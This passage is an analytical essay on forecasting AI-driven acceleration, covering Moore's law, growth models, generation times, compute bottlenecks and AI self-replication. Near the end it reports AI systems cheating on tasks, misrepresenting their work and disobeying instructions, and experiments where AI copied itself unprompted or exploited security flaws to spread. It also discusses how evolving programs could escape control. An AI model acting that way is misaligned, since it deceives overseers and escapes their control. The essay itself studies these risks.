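In this model, the speed of computers gives little warning, because it follows a fairly ordinary Moore's law until quite late. With an 18-month doubling time at the start, computers contribute a tenth as much as people about five years before the infinity, and the trend is then only 10% faster than usual. Computers don't match the human contribution until the last 18 months.

Moravec thought his assumption about knowledge was "surely too optimistic", since new discoveries often make old ones obsolete instead of adding to them. But weaker assumptions also led to infinities. In his *SIMPLER Equations for Vinge's Technological Singularity* (2003), a quantity x grows at a rate of x raised to some power p. If p is 1, growth is exponential. If p is any larger, x reaches infinity after 1/(p − 1) units of time, which is one unit for p = 2, ten for p = 1.1 and a hundred for p = 1.01.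 Someone who measured p as 1.1 when it was really 1.05 would predict infinity in 10 units of time instead of 20. Models of this kind can therefore all predict accelerating growth but give very different dates for the infinity.

In a 1999 mailing-list thread, *Re: Hans Moravec*, Hal Finney objected that knowledge could not keep growing in proportion to computing power, because returns would diminish and coordinating more and more computers and people would waste some of the effort. Another participant thought it was a more serious problem to try to reinvent fifty years of research on economic growth with such equations.

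The infinities are not a good reason to reject the models. Anders Sandberg, in *An overview of models of technological singularity* (2010), compares them to the infinities in theories of gravity, which mark where a theory stops applying but leave it useful elsewhere. He would judge a growth model mainly by how well it fits the past and present. That test is sensible, but it can't distinguish between calendar time and researcher time, because both fit the past equally well.

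### If every generation of chips is harder

Commenters on "The Weak Inside View" raised the more damaging objection that engineers solve the easier problems first, so each doubling requires more work than the last. One commenter argued that chip makers already need more help from machines in each generation just to keep the doubling time constant. If so, smarter or faster designers might only maintain the current pace.

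Whether they would depends on how quickly the work grows. Suppose again that the researchers run on their own chips and that the first doubling takes 18 months, but that each doubling takes more researcher time than the one before:

| Researcher time for each doubling, compared with the last | Calendar time for the first four doublings, in months | What happens after that |
|---|---|---|
| The same | 18, 9, 4.5, 2.25 | Infinite speed by month 36 |
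| 1.5 times as much | 18, 13.5, 10.1, 7.6 | Infinite speed by month 72 |
| Twice as much | 18, 18, 18, 18 | A steady 18 months per doubling |
| Three times as much | 18, 27, 40.5, 60.75 | Progress keeps slowing down |

Rising difficulty can cancel the speed-up only if each doubling takes at least twice as much research as the last. A smaller rise delays the speed-up but doesn't prevent it.

Yudkowsky describes once asking Kurzweil why his graph showed computers matching a brain, then a thousand brains, then a billion, all on the same historical trend. Kurzweil answered that superintelligence would keep Moore's law going. When Yudkowsky suggested that faster engineers should speed the law up, Kurzweil replied that the problems might get harder at the same rate as the superintelligence got better at solving them.

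The reply was off the cuff, and Yudkowsky warns against treating it as Kurzweil's settled position. Kurzweil's published curve already had a shrinking doubling time, so he expected some acceleration. Sandberg also quotes a more considered argument that Kurzweil made in a discussion with Moravec and the writer Vernor Vinge. Kurzweil doubted that knowledge could grow at a rate proportional to its size raised to a power greater than 1. He thought a network with n users was worth about n × log n, because each user gains only a little from each extra member. Growth at that rate is faster than exponential but never reaches infinity. This is a reasonable argument against Moravec's equations, but it doesn't support a fixed doubling time.

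Yudkowsky gives two arguments against the idea that each doubling gets harder at exactly the rate that researchers get faster. First, if each doubling had always needed twice as much research as the last, human engineers working at a constant speed would have taken 18 months for one doubling, three years for the next and six for the one after, but they kept up a fairly steady exponential pace. Second, if the research needed had been growing more slowly than that, it would be a strange coincidence for chips to become much harder to improve just as machines took over the research.

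The second answer is good, but the first assumes that total human effort stayed constant, which it did not. Yudkowsky himself lists as evidence that Intel had spent exponentially more money and researcher-hours on successive generations of chips. He adds that this investment grew more slowly than computing power, and credits Shulman with making the same point by remarking that Intel does not employ 343 million people. The table implies that researchers running on their own chips would still accelerate if the effort needed for each doubling rose by less than a factor of two.

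However, Intel's spending may understate how much harder the problems became. The engineers also had better computers every year, and if Jed was right about how much those helped, they offset part of the growing difficulty. The size of this effect still has to be measured, and economists have since collected records of research effort that bear on it. Even if the effect is large, Moore's law would keep a fixed calendar pace only if the effort grew by just the right amount.

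The industry's timetable makes the record even harder to interpret. Yudkowsky suggests in a footnote that Intel may have adjusted its research spending to meet the industry's expectations, while the underlying difficulty rose and fell irregularly. Someone at Intel must have made those decisions, so it should be possible to find out, but he knew of no easy way to check. Such a timetable follows calendar time because the industry's customers live on calendar time. If researchers sped up, whether the timetable sped up too would depend on who was buying the chips.

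### The Phillips curve and the Lucas critique

Economists had a similar problem in the 1970s with a trend that fitted the data well until people relied on it. On the Phillips curve, lower unemployment goes with higher inflation, which seemed to mean that a government could reduce unemployment by accepting more inflation. But the data came from years when the US Federal Reserve was trying to keep inflation moderate. When it abandoned that goal to push unemployment down further, employers and workers came to expect inflation and planned for it. The curve shifted, and the country had high inflation and high unemployment at the same time.

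In 1976 the economist Robert Lucas argued that a relationship observed under one policy may not hold under another, because people's behavior depends on the policy. His argument, now called the Lucas critique, implies that economists should predict a new policy's effects by modeling what the policy doesn't change, such as people's preferences and the available technology, and working out the rest from there.

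Yudkowsky treats Moore's law like the Phillips curve. The researchers' speed corresponds to the policy, since it stayed constant throughout the period the data cover. A forecast for faster researchers should start from how much knowledge each generation of chips requires and how quickly researchers gain knowledge as measured in their own subjective time, because their speed doesn't change either of these.

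The Phillips curve moved because people anticipated inflation, and nothing comparable happens in transistors. The comparison therefore shows only that a stable relationship can depend on a condition nobody has varied. The Lucas critique also doesn't establish which way the relationship would change if that condition did. Yudkowsky gets the direction from a separate premise, that faster thinking helps people design chips.

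The critique also applies to his own hypothesis. "One doubling per 18 months of researcher time" is a pattern observed while budgets and the number of engineers were growing and tools were steadily improving. Nobody has shown that it would hold if those conditions changed. This is a better reason than the infinity to distrust the figure of 36 months.

### Trusting the graph anyway

One commenter on "The Weak Inside View" accepted that chips might follow a different path after machines took over, but saw no way to benefit from knowing this. The commenter said that companies that had planned for progress faster or slower than Moore's law had failed, while those that followed the graph had done well. The commenter argued that the graph becomes less reliable the further it extends, but that no other method ever becomes more reliable than the graph.

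Yudkowsky answered by extrapolating the graph to the point where chips can run a mind a million times faster than a brain. Such a mind would do ten million years of thinking in ten calendar years, yet according to the graph, chips would become a hundred times faster in that time, just as they would with human engineers. He found this absurd, but the commenter didn't, and Yudkowsky admitted that he had no idea how to argue the point further.

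He couldn't think of a historical case where extending a trend and reasoning roughly about its causes gave opposite answers, but the intercontinental missile is a fair example. Thinking about rockets would have revealed a jump that the graph of ocean crossings did not show. The commenter's rule also fails for the cost of computation after 1940, though someone who knew about vacuum tubes could have predicted the direction of the break much better than its size.

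Hanson objected to Yudkowsky's method. Hanson relied mainly on ideas from the economics of growth, which other people had tested on many cases, while Yudkowsky used notions he had largely worked out for himself. In "Test Near, Apply Far", an essay from their debate, Hanson argued that it is "way too easy" to invent new abstractions, and that people should test them on familiar matters, where there is plenty of data to check them against, before applying them to distant ones. For example, when companies ask him whether prediction markets can forecast the distant future, he says yes, but that anyone who doubts prediction markets should test them on topics where there will be many similar forecasts over a short time.

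In response to this advice, Yudkowsky asked which ideas, tested only on earlier animals, would have predicted what human intelligence would do. Hanson conceded that an observer before humans existed might not have had enough evidence to predict this well. His concession doesn't help Yudkowsky much, because if no tested idea would have worked, an untested one would probably have failed too.

He also asked Hanson whether Moore's law would have continued on the same calendar if the computers of 1970 had been able to run a researcher at human speed. By 1985, after ten doublings, the researcher would have been thinking about a thousand times as fast as a person. The next 18 months would have given that researcher about 1,500 years to design one more generation of chips. It's hard to believe that this would have made no difference, even without a new theory of intelligence.

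Hanson's warning is strongest as an objection to the equations in *Sustained Strong Recursion*. He called the model "extremely stark" and said that it left out what even the simplest standard growth models include. He also said that a loop in which each improvement helps the next doesn't always accelerate. Both criticisms are right, and Yudkowsky agreed with the second. But the warning is a much weaker objection to the claim that faster researchers would make faster progress. Growth economists also explain progress by a stock of knowledge that nobody can observe directly, so the basic idea is not new or unique to Yudkowsky. Hanson didn't expect the old pace to continue either, and he predicted from earlier transitions that the whole economy would come to double within weeks or months.

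### What the objection does to a forecast

Yudkowsky's argument refutes the assumption that chips will keep doubling on a fixed schedule after machines take over the research. That assumption holds only if researchers' speed makes no difference or if the problems get harder at exactly the rate needed to offset faster research, and there is no good evidence for either. A forecaster who extends a trend from the period of human research to predict when computers will reach a billion times human power has no reason to trust the date.

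The argument weakens forecasts much less if they end before the change. As long as people do most of the research, researcher time and calendar time pass at the same rate, so it makes no difference which of them Moore's law follows. Forecasters can still use the trend to estimate what a computer will cost in five years, with the usual margin of error. It is hard to know when to stop relying on the trend, however, because programs can take over the research gradually. In Moravec's mixed model, a forecaster who ignored a one-tenth contribution from computers would make an error of about 10% in the current rate of progress, but ignoring it for the next five years would ruin the forecast.

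It also leaves open the possibility that something other than research sets the pace. If chip makers must wait months for a factory test run, thinking faster doesn't shorten the wait. Yudkowsky allows for this by counting the time robots and instruments need as well as researchers' thinking time. If those machines ran no faster than before, progress could continue at the old calendar pace for reasons that have nothing to do with Moore's law.

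Judging by METR's assessment of Anthropic, progress per calendar year had begun to change in AI research by late 2026, but not yet visibly in chips. Programmers can try a new idea as soon as they have a free computer, while chip designers have to wait for a factory to make the chip.

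## What limits the pace once machines do the research

After machines took over the research, the pace of hardware improvement would depend on how quickly the problems got harder and how long the factory work and experiments took. Economists have measured the first of these for chips.

### Eighteen times the research for each doubling

In *Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?* (2020), Nicholas Bloom, Charles Jones, John Van Reenen and Michael Webb found that doubling chip density took about 18 times as much research effort in 2014 as in 1971. Density still doubled about every two years throughout that period.

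That is a large increase, but it was spread over 21 or 22 doublings, so each doubling took only about 14% more research than the one before. Each would have to take twice as much research as the last to cancel the speed-up of researchers running on their own chips. If thinking were the only thing that took time and the first doubling took 18 months, a 14% rise per doubling would move Yudkowsky's date for infinite speed from month 36 to month 42.

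Bloom and colleagues measured effort by spending. As with Intel, this may understate how much harder the research became, because the engineers also had better computers every year. For the difficulty to have doubled with each doubling of chip density, each doubling of computing power would have had to make the engineers about 1.75 times as productive. That gain seems too large, because many of the experiments behind a new manufacturing process are physical.

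Chip companies kept up with Moore's law by roughly doubling their research effort every ten years. An industry can do this for decades by hiring, but not forever. If the researchers were programs, a company could add them as fast as it could find computers to run them, and every doubling of computation per dollar would let the same budget run twice as many. But doubling the number of copies would help less than doubling their speed, because some copies will duplicate each other's work.

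### The growth model and r

Since 2025, many researchers have studied automated AI research with a model that Jones published in 1995 for economic growth. Chan, Winter and colleagues (2026), in *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?*, write it as

dA/dt = A^(1 − β) × E^λ

Here A is the quality of AI software, such as how little computation it needs to reach a given result, and E is the amount of research labor. The exponent λ (lambda) accounts for duplicated effort. If λ is 1, doubling the number of researchers doubles the rate of progress, and if λ is 0.5, it makes progress only about 1.4 times as fast. The exponent β (beta) measures how quickly ideas get harder to find. If β is 0, the same effort always produces the same percentage improvement. If λ and β are both 1, each doubling of A takes twice as much work as the last.

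Now suppose that programs do all the research on a fixed stock of chips. Software that is twice as efficient can run twice as many researchers on those chips, so E is proportional to A. Substituting this into the equation shows that the percentage growth rate of A is proportional to A^(λ − β). Progress therefore speeds up if λ is larger than β. Researchers usually express this as a ratio, r = λ/β, and call it the returns to research effort. The next table assumes that λ is 1 and that the first doubling takes 4.5 months, a recent estimate for how fast better software halves the computation needed for training:

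| r | First four doublings, in months | What happens after that |
|---|---|---|
| 0.7 | 4.5, 6.1, 8.2, 11.0 | Progress keeps slowing down |
| 1 | 4.5, 4.5, 4.5, 4.5 | A steady 4.5 months per doubling |
| 1.2 | 4.5, 4.0, 3.6, 3.2 | Infinite quality by month 41 |
| 1.9 | 4.5, 3.2, 2.3, 1.7 | Infinite quality by month 16 |

When r is below 1, software keeps improving, but each doubling takes longer than the last. An r above 1 can't last forever, because software eventually gets close to some physical limit.

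When growth is steady, r also equals the number of times results double each time research effort doubles, so r can be estimated from history. Chip density doubled 21 or 22 times while research effort doubled a little over four times, so r for chips was about 5. If r alone determined the pace, chips would accelerate more easily than software.

### Ho and Whitfill's estimates for AI software

Ho and Whitfill (2025), in *The software intelligence explosion debate needs experiments*, estimated r for computer vision, reinforcement learning and language models. They measured effort by counting published papers, and results by how fast the computation needed for a given performance had fallen. Their central estimates ran from 1.2 to 1.9. The 90% range for language models was 1.1 to 3.2. The ranges for the other two fields, 0.7 to 2.1 and 0.4 to 2.7, include values above and below 1.

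Ho and Whitfill acknowledge that their data are poor. A count of papers on language models leaves out ideas from other fields, such as residual connections, which came from computer vision and let signals bypass layers of a network. Their only measure of results was an average growth rate for each field, so they had to assume that software had improved steadily.

Ho and Whitfill also tried measuring effort by OpenAI's staff and its spending on computation from 2022 to 2025. On a logarithmic scale, staff grew by 0.85 a year, spending on computation by 1.3, and the efficiency of language models by 1.1. They gave computation two thirds of the weight, roughly its share of research spending, so total effort grew by about 1.15 a year. Dividing the growth in efficiency by the growth in effort gives an r of about 0.96, just below the threshold of 1.

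Chan and colleagues turned the estimates based on papers into a forecast. Averaged across the three fields, λ is 1.40 and β is 1.01, so each doubling would take 76% as long as the one before. After about 17 months, progress would be ten times as fast as it is today.

This forecast is less certain than the estimates of r, because the speed-up depends on the difference between λ and β, whereas r is their ratio. A λ of 1.40 means doubling the number of researchers makes progress 2.6 times as fast. Ho and Whitfill call such values unrealistic, and hope their data can be used to estimate the ratio even though they can't be used to estimate λ and β separately. If r stays at 1.39, the tenfold speed-up takes about 23 months when λ is 1 and about 44 months when λ is 0.5.

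The estimates of r could also be too high or too low. Training runs grew enormously during the period they cover, and some software improvements work well only in large runs, so r might be lower on a fixed stock of chips. But most estimates leave out improvements made after a model's main training, and including them would raise r.

### Why generation time matters

In the growth model, a company with infinitely many researchers would make infinite progress immediately. Ho and Whitfill object that even these researchers would have to wait for experiments to finish. In *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* (2026), the philosopher Toby Ord works out how such waits change the mathematics.

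Ord's central quantity is generation time, the time one feedback loop takes, from a system to the successor it helps build. The growth model has no generation time because it assumes that every tiny improvement helps the researchers immediately. In practice, the improvement arrives in a step when the new system is ready. If each loop takes at least a month, at most 120 can happen in the next ten years. Each loop improves the system by a finite amount, so its capability is still finite after 120 loops, however large the steps.

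Growth can still be faster than exponential. For example, if dA/dt = A² and improvements take effect continuously, A reaches infinity at a finite date. If improvements arrive in steps of fixed length, each step roughly squares A, doubling its number of digits, but A remains finite.

Ord also shows that some continuous equations produce growth that is faster than exponential but does not become infinite in finite time. One example is dA/dt = A × log A, which Kurzweil preferred to Moravec's equations. Such equations are a narrow case, however, and fixed steps produce this kind of growth much more easily.

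For A to reach infinity at a finite date, infinitely many loops have to fit in before it, so generation time must shrink towards zero quickly enough for the total to stay finite. Suppose the first loop takes a year. If every loop is 10% shorter than the last, all of them fit into ten years, and A reaches infinity by then even if each loop adds only the same small amount. If instead the second loop takes half a year, the third a third of a year and so on, generation time still approaches zero, but the total grows without limit. A million loops take about 14 years, and A can't reach infinity at a finite date however much each loop improves it.

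Ord thinks generation times probably have a minimum. A program can rewrite the tools and instructions around a model in seconds, but those gains would soon run out if the model stayed the same, and training a better model takes months. If each generation also improves the system by the same percentage, growth starts as an exponential at human speed, accelerates as generations get shorter, and settles into a faster exponential when they reach the minimum. Later, growth levels off as the system approaches a limit on its abilities.

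Li, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *The Singularity Has a Distribution*, use different equations and reach a similar result: any fixed delay before improvements take effect prevents growth from becoming infinite. They also study a version without delay in which improvements arrive at random times. In that version, the uncertainty about the time remaining until the explosion never shrinks as a share of that time, even if the forecaster knows every parameter.

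Progress could still be fast even if its speed can't become infinite. As Ord points out, a constant tenfold speed-up would produce ten years of human progress every year. Forecasts that assumed the old pace would then be badly wrong.

### A chip cycle that is half construction

Suppose a new generation of chips takes 18 months to produce, with nine months spent on thinking and nine on construction and test runs. Each generation doubles chip speed, and the researchers run on the newest chips. Construction takes as long as before.

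| Generation | Thinking, in months | Construction, in months | Total, in months | Months so far |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1st | 9 | 9 | 18 | 18 |
| 2nd | 4.5 | 9 | 13.5 | 31.5 |
| 3rd | 2.25 | 9 | 11.25 | 42.75 |
| 4th | 1.1 | 9 | 10.1 | 52.9 |
| 10th | about half a day | 9 | 9 | 108 |

The doubling time approaches nine months, so growth ends up exponential at twice the old rate. Ten doublings take nine years, compared with 15 years for human engineers. In Yudkowsky's example, where everything sped up with the researchers, ten doublings took just under three years.

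By the tenth generation, the researchers think 512 times as fast as people, but they spend almost all their time waiting for the factory. They could use the wait to plan a bigger improvement. If every generation made chips four times as fast instead of twice, the cycle would still approach nine months, but the doubling time would approach four and a half months. The floor on generation time therefore limits the pace only if something also limits how much each generation can improve. Chips probably have such a limit, because engineers learn a lot from building one generation before they attempt the next.

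The researchers could also work on speeding up construction. If they shortened it by a tenth each time, infinitely many generations would fit into the same 108 months. The shortening can't go on forever, but the nine months in the example is not a fixed minimum. A forecaster would need to know the shortest possible construction time, which a record of human engineers building factories at the usual pace doesn't show.

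### Software, chip technology and chip production

AI can improve AI through several feedback loops, and their generation times differ greatly. Forethought's *Three Types of Intelligence Explosion* (2025) compares three of them, with rough guesses at whether each would accelerate on its own after full automation and how far it could go before reaching physical limits:

| Loop | Main delays | Chance of acceleration | Possible improvement |
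|---|---|---|---|
| Software | About three months to train a new model; less for later adjustments | about 50% | about 10¹² times |
| Chip technology | Months to bring new technology into factories; many more to print the chips | about 65% | about 10⁶ times |
| Chip production | Years to build new factories | about 80% | about 10⁵ times, using energy captured on Earth |

The slower feedback loops are more likely to accelerate. Forethought reports that each doubling of hardware research led to about five doublings of computation per dollar, which agrees with the figure for chip density. Doubling only the thinking would produce fewer doublings, because the research budgets also paid for equipment. If machines could build every part of a chip factory, including more machines, chip output would double each time the number of machines doubled.

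The loops can also combine. Forethought estimates a 75% chance of acceleration from software and chip technology together, and a 90% chance from all three loops. These estimates are judgments about the technology and don't account for regulation or war.

Moore's law mostly belongs to the chip technology loop, so the chip trend could continue at its usual pace while software changed very quickly, and anyone watching only that trend would see nothing unusual. The 17 months in Chan and colleagues' forecast would pass before a company could open a new chip factory it had ordered on the first day.

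Forethought describes three scenarios that it finds fairly plausible. In the first, software and chip research are too weak to accelerate by themselves. Growth starts at about the pace of 2020 to 2024 and speeds up as machines take over factories. In the second, software improves about a thousandfold, then stalls until better chips arrive. In the third, software improves at least a millionfold within months, and the resulting AI shortens the delays in chip-making before software improvements run out. A hardware trend would limit the pace for years in the first scenario and for much less time in the third.

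The main delay in the software loop is training, which can take three months or more. Companies can partly avoid it by repeatedly improving a model they have already trained, or by finding training methods that need less computation. Chan and colleagues say it is unclear how far either approach can go. This matters a lot for a software explosion because five or six training runs in sequence would use up the whole 17 months.

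### Whether scarce computation would hold software back

Even with short training runs, researchers need computers to test their ideas. If computation is the scarce input, adding more automated researchers would soon stop helping, and software might improve only as fast as companies could get more chips. Moore's law would then limit software progress too.

Economists use a number called ρ (rho) to describe how well one input can replace another. If ρ is 0, more labor can always make up for scarce computation, though at a worse and worse rate. If ρ is below 0, more labor can make up for it only up to a point. Forethought's *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent a Software Intelligence Explosion?* considers a ρ of −0.2, at which an unlimited supply of superintelligent researchers would make software progress about 30 times as fast. The limit depends heavily on ρ. If labor and computation start with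 equal weight, the limit is 2^(1/0.2), or 32, at −0.2, but only 4 at −0.5 and about 1,000 at −0.1. Nobody has a good estimate of ρ for AI research.

Even when a bottleneck allows research to speed up 30-fold, the feedback loop can stop accelerating well before research reaches that ceiling. When Ho and Whitfill assumed a ρ of 0 and gave computation two thirds of the weight, the effective value of r fell by two thirds. Their central estimates fell from between 1.2 and 1.9 to between 0.4 and 0.6, which is too low for software to accelerate by itself.

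If ρ is below 0, software in the growth model eventually grows r times as fast as the computation available for experiments. OpenAI's spending on computation doubled about every 6.4 months from 2022 to 2025. At that rate of growth, and with an r of 1.4, software would double every 4.6 months, about today's pace. Automated research would still produce a burst of progress at first, but software would then settle back to about its present pace, and would keep it only as long as companies could keep increasing their computation that quickly.

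The evidence on whether computation is a bottleneck depends on what researchers count as an experiment. In a 2025 analysis, Parker Whitfill and Cheryl Wu found that labor could replace computation fairly well if experiments of any size were useful. If experiments had to grow along with the largest training runs, the two inputs were strong complements, and software progress could not accelerate by itself. Better software would not remove that limit, because it reduces the computation a given experiment needs but also makes the largest training runs more powerful, so the experiments needed to learn about them have to grow too. Josephson (2025) also argues in *How fast can algorithms advance capabilities?* that the improvements that help most at large scale take the most computation to find and test.

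There are also good reasons to doubt a severe bottleneck. Researchers can already predict some results of large training runs from very small ones, and better researchers might learn to do this more reliably. The ratio of computation to researchers has also changed by several orders of magnitude over the history of AI. If the two were strong complements, a shortage of either should have nearly halted progress, but progress continued. This argument is weaker if progress depends on the number of experiments close in size to the largest training runs, since these runs grew along with the supply of computation.

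Ho and Whitfill suggest settling the question by giving researchers randomly chosen computing budgets and comparing how much they discover. This would be a better test than fitting more curves to the same historical data, but expensive, because some budgets would have to cover frontier training runs.

### Thorstad's case against sustained acceleration

The philosopher David Thorstad (2024), in *Against the singularity hypothesis*, argues against the idea that self-improving AI will quickly become orders of magnitude more intelligent than people. Thorstad grants for the sake of argument that machines may approach human intelligence, and instead attacks the assumption that growth will keep accelerating after that, for five reasons:

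- The claim is extraordinary and needs correspondingly strong evidence.
- Good ideas become harder to find, as Bloom and colleagues' figures for chips illustrate.
- A single bottleneck can slow the whole process. If nine tenths of an algorithm can run faster and the rest cannot, it can become at most ten times as fast.
- Growth eventually runs into physical limits, such as heat and the size of atoms.
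- Intelligence grows much more slowly than the hardware behind it.

Thorstad is right to demand strong evidence, because a good fit to the past doesn't guarantee that acceleration will last. In 1960 Heinz von Foerster and colleagues fitted an accelerating curve to world population that reached infinity on November 13, 2026. Li and colleagues noted that the population was still finite a month before that date, and Thorstad cites a United Nations projection that it will level off at around 11 billion by 2100.

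Thorstad writes that even slowly diminishing returns become severe over many rounds of self-improvement. That is true, but the number of automated researchers also grows with each round, so the argument about ideas is weaker than it looks. Over the period that Bloom and colleagues studied, the research needed to double chip density rose 18-fold, while chips became about three million times as dense. Forethought's *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025) replies more generally that feedback could outweigh diminishing returns. Whether it does depends on r, and can't be settled just by showing that ideas get harder to find.

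In an earlier version of the paper, Thorstad (2022) uses the same figures against Bostrom. In *Superintelligence* (2014), Bostrom assumed that chips had doubled every 18 months with roughly constant effort, and concluded that a system contributing effort in proportion to its own ability would grow to infinity. Thorstad correctly objects that effort was far from constant, but correcting the mistake changes little. In Bostrom's equation, growth was proportional to the square of the system's ability. With an 18-fold rise in effort, it is proportional to ability raised to a power of about 1.8, so ability still grows to infinity.

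Thorstad's better objection to Bostrom's argument is that transistor counts do not measure intelligence. The count on the largest chips grew about 33-million-fold between 1972 and 2022, but few would say that computers became 33 million times as intelligent. Thorstad cites a study of chess, Go, protein folding, weather forecasting and oil exploration, in which exponential growth in computation produced only linear gains in performance.

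Part of that result comes from the choice of scale. Ord explains that Elo ratings, the usual measure in chess and Go, are logarithms of a player's strength. If a program's rating rises by the same amount every year, its odds of beating a fixed opponent multiply by the same factor every year, so its progress could equally be called exponential. Thorstad asked for measures of ability that grow exponentially, and METR's time horizons have since provided one. But they don't measure intelligence in general either. Ord notes that a time horizon could become infinite if a system stopped making mistakes on one kind of task.

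Thorstad's remaining arguments, about bottlenecks and physical limits, are good reasons to expect acceleration to end eventually, but they don't show that it would end soon. Thorstad concedes that diminishing returns may not severely threaten research that goes only a little beyond current knowledge. A tenfold speed-up lasting two years would fall far short of the singularity Thorstad has in mind, but it would be enough to make a forecast based on Moore's law badly wrong.

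### How much AI research was automated in 2026

AI does a rapidly growing share of the work at AI companies. Chan and colleagues report that AI wrote a few percent of Anthropic's approved code in January 2025 and over 80% in May 2026. The share of research and development that AI completed with only high-level human supervision rose from 1% in March 2026 to 26% in August. According to figures that Li and colleagues cite, AI agents at OpenAI were running for 3.1 workdays per human workday by mid-August.

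The 26% figure is more relevant to the pace of research than the share of code. If that 26% of the work took no time and everything else went on as before, research would be about 1.35 times as fast. AI also helps people with the other 74%, so the real speed-up could be larger, but for automation alone to make research ten times as fast, programs would have to do 90% of the work. The last tasks to be automated matter more than the first, because going from 80% to 90% would double the pace, while going from nothing to 10% would raise it by only a ninth.

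AI systems still fail in ways that require people to step in. Chan and colleagues report that these systems sometimes disobey instructions, cheat on tasks or misrepresent their work, and that success on benchmarks doesn't always make real work faster. GPT-6 failed some of OpenAI's debugging tasks that experienced researchers can complete in hours or days. But Chan and colleagues also describe an automated system that came up with its own projects, tested them and wrote a paper that was accepted by reviewers for a workshop at a leading machine-learning conference, though workshops can have looser standards than the conference itself.

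Chan and colleagues estimate that OpenAI can generate about 10¹³ tokens (pieces of text) a day, and that a day of a researcher's work takes about 500,000. If AI reaches the level of expert researchers, that would be enough for the equivalent of 20 million of them, with a range from 2 million to 200 million, whereas the leading companies employ thousands of people. The estimate assumes that expert-level systems would cost no more to run than today's, and that OpenAI would devote all of its computing power for running models to research, leaving none for customers.

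Chan and colleagues judge that AI research cannot yet keep accelerating without more people or chips, but that the newest systems are probably getting close to making this possible. Extending METR's recent trend in the length of test tasks that AI can complete, they tentatively suggest that AI could complete research projects lasting several months by mid-2028. That date depends on the trend carrying over to real research, but the task lengths that OpenAI and Google reported for their own work in 2026 were far shorter than the trend implied.

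## How fast non-biological replicators could multiply

Machines could speed up progress by doing research faster. They could also copy themselves, and a population that does so has its own doubling time, which depends on how many successors each machine leaves and how long it takes to leave them (the generation time).

Yudkowsky gives the example of the first nuclear reactor, which ran in Chicago in December 1942. Each neutron led to an average of 1.0006 new ones, and the number of neutrons doubled every two minutes. Growth was that slow because the reactor depended on the 0.6% of neutrons that emerge late, from the decay of fission products. If the neutrons that emerge at once had been enough to reach the same average without the late ones, their number would have doubled every tenth of a second, more than a thousand times faster.

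A generation of non-biological replicators could last minutes if someone copies a program to another computer, or years if a factory builds another factory. Neither generation time has to match the doubling time of a hardware trend.

### Whether present AI is a replicator

AI companies already copy their programs, vary them and keep the versions that work best. In 2026 *PNAS* published an exchange about whether this could turn into evolution that nobody controls. It began with *Evolvable AI*, in which the biologists Viktor Müller and Eörs Szathmáry and the AI researcher Luc Steels expect that AI systems may soon be able to undergo Darwinian evolution. In what they call breeder scenarios, people decide what counts as success and control reproduction. In ecosystem scenarios, selection comes from an open environment and people lose control. Experiments with simple digital organisms suggest what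 might follow. In one called Tierra, self-copying programs competed for memory and processing time, and parasites evolved although nobody had selected for them.

*AI species evolving like organisms may soon emerge*, a press release from the HUN-REN Centre for Ecological Research, gives reasons to doubt that people who breed AI programs can stay in control of them. Thousands of years of breeding made farm animals easier to control, but AI developers select for intelligence, which could help a program escape. Any imperfect attempt to stop programs from copying themselves would also favor the ones that evade it, just as antibiotics favor resistant bacteria.

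The philosopher Maarten Boudry replies in *Are the Brooms Multiplying Yet?* that AI is domesticated, not feral. One of the trio's examples is the Darwin Gödel Machine, a system in which coding agents produce modified versions of themselves. Boudry notes that people chose the coding tests that largely determine which agents reproduce. Having many selectors doesn't make selection blind either, since thousands of separate farmers and dog owners bred the old crops and dogs. He adds that chess programs have become far stronger than any person without becoming harder to control. That comparison is weak because a chess program can only choose moves, while an agent that writes code and uses the internet has some means of escape.

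Müller, Steels and Szathmáry (2026), in *Reply to Boudry*, cite experiments in which AI systems copied themselves without explicit prompting, or reached other machines by exploiting security flaws. They concede that this behavior is not yet a result of evolution, but say that it could allow uncontrolled evolution to begin. They also argue that developers can judge a complex system only by its behavior, and so could miss rare catastrophic failures. Boudry replies in *What Does AI Want?* that dog breeders also worked from appearances for millennia, without knowing any genetics.

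The two sides disagree mainly about how soon AI might go feral. Boudry finds it plausible that some AI will eventually do so, and he would ban the release of self-replicating agents. Rana and Singh (2026) point out in *Evolvable AI needs operational risk thresholds* that regulators need measurable thresholds before they can use the distinction.

Whether AI is domesticated or feral matters less for how fast it multiplies. Chickens outnumber every other kind of bird because people feed them. Similarly, a company will buy chips for a program that customers pay for, whereas a feral program would have to steal or earn its computing power. Present AI is therefore a replicator in roughly the way a crop is, and its domestication is no reason to expect slow growth in its numbers.

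Domestication matters more for how soon programs might evolve goals of their own. Boudry thinks blind selection would need thousands of generations to produce a drive for self-preservation, and elsewhere speaks of millions. A thousand generations would take six weeks if each lasted an hour, but 250 years if each needed a three-month training run.

### Language models that copy themselves

In *Self-Replicating Language Models* (2026), the artificial-life researcher Arend Hintze tested several ways for a language model to reproduce. The simplest is to copy the file that holds its weights, the numbers it learned in training. This is quick, but the copy is exact, so selection has no variation to act on.

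In another method, a tiny model writes out a program. Running the program builds a new model and trains it on the program's own text, so that the new model can write it out too. This is von Neumann's scheme, in which a single description is both followed as instructions and copied. The model sometimes gets a character wrong, and these errors are the mutations.

In Hintze's first replicator, every mutation was fatal, because almost any change to the code broke it. Hintze then had Claude Opus 5.5, the AI model that wrote the study's code, produce a deliberately poor copier with 48 extra lines that adjust its settings. Damage to one of these lines changes how well the model learns without breaking the program. A hundred such models each started with a fixed amount of computation. In 16 generations, the share of offspring that were exact copies rose from 5.5% to 92%, mostly because of two mutations.

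Fast copying does not always lead to fast growth. In an earlier run, Hintze chose parents by how few resources they used to replicate. A mutant that hardly trained its offspring took over, but the offspring could not reproduce, and the population died out in the next generation.

Hintze also let tiny models copy their own weights with random changes. At the highest mutation rate, most populations died out because damage built up faster than selection could remove it. Twelve others stopped changing because, in each, a mutation had turned the line of code that made the changes into a comment, which the computer ignores, so every later copy was exact. Populations that kept evolving improved only slightly at their task.

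A real language model is much harder to copy by training. Hintze trained a new network on the output of Qwen3-0.6B, a very small model by current standards. After about two days on a rented Nvidia H200 chip, the offspring could reproduce the copying program almost perfectly, but on standard tests it had recovered only about a third of its parent's advantage over guessing. Making a hundred better copies would take about four and a half years on a single consumer graphics card.

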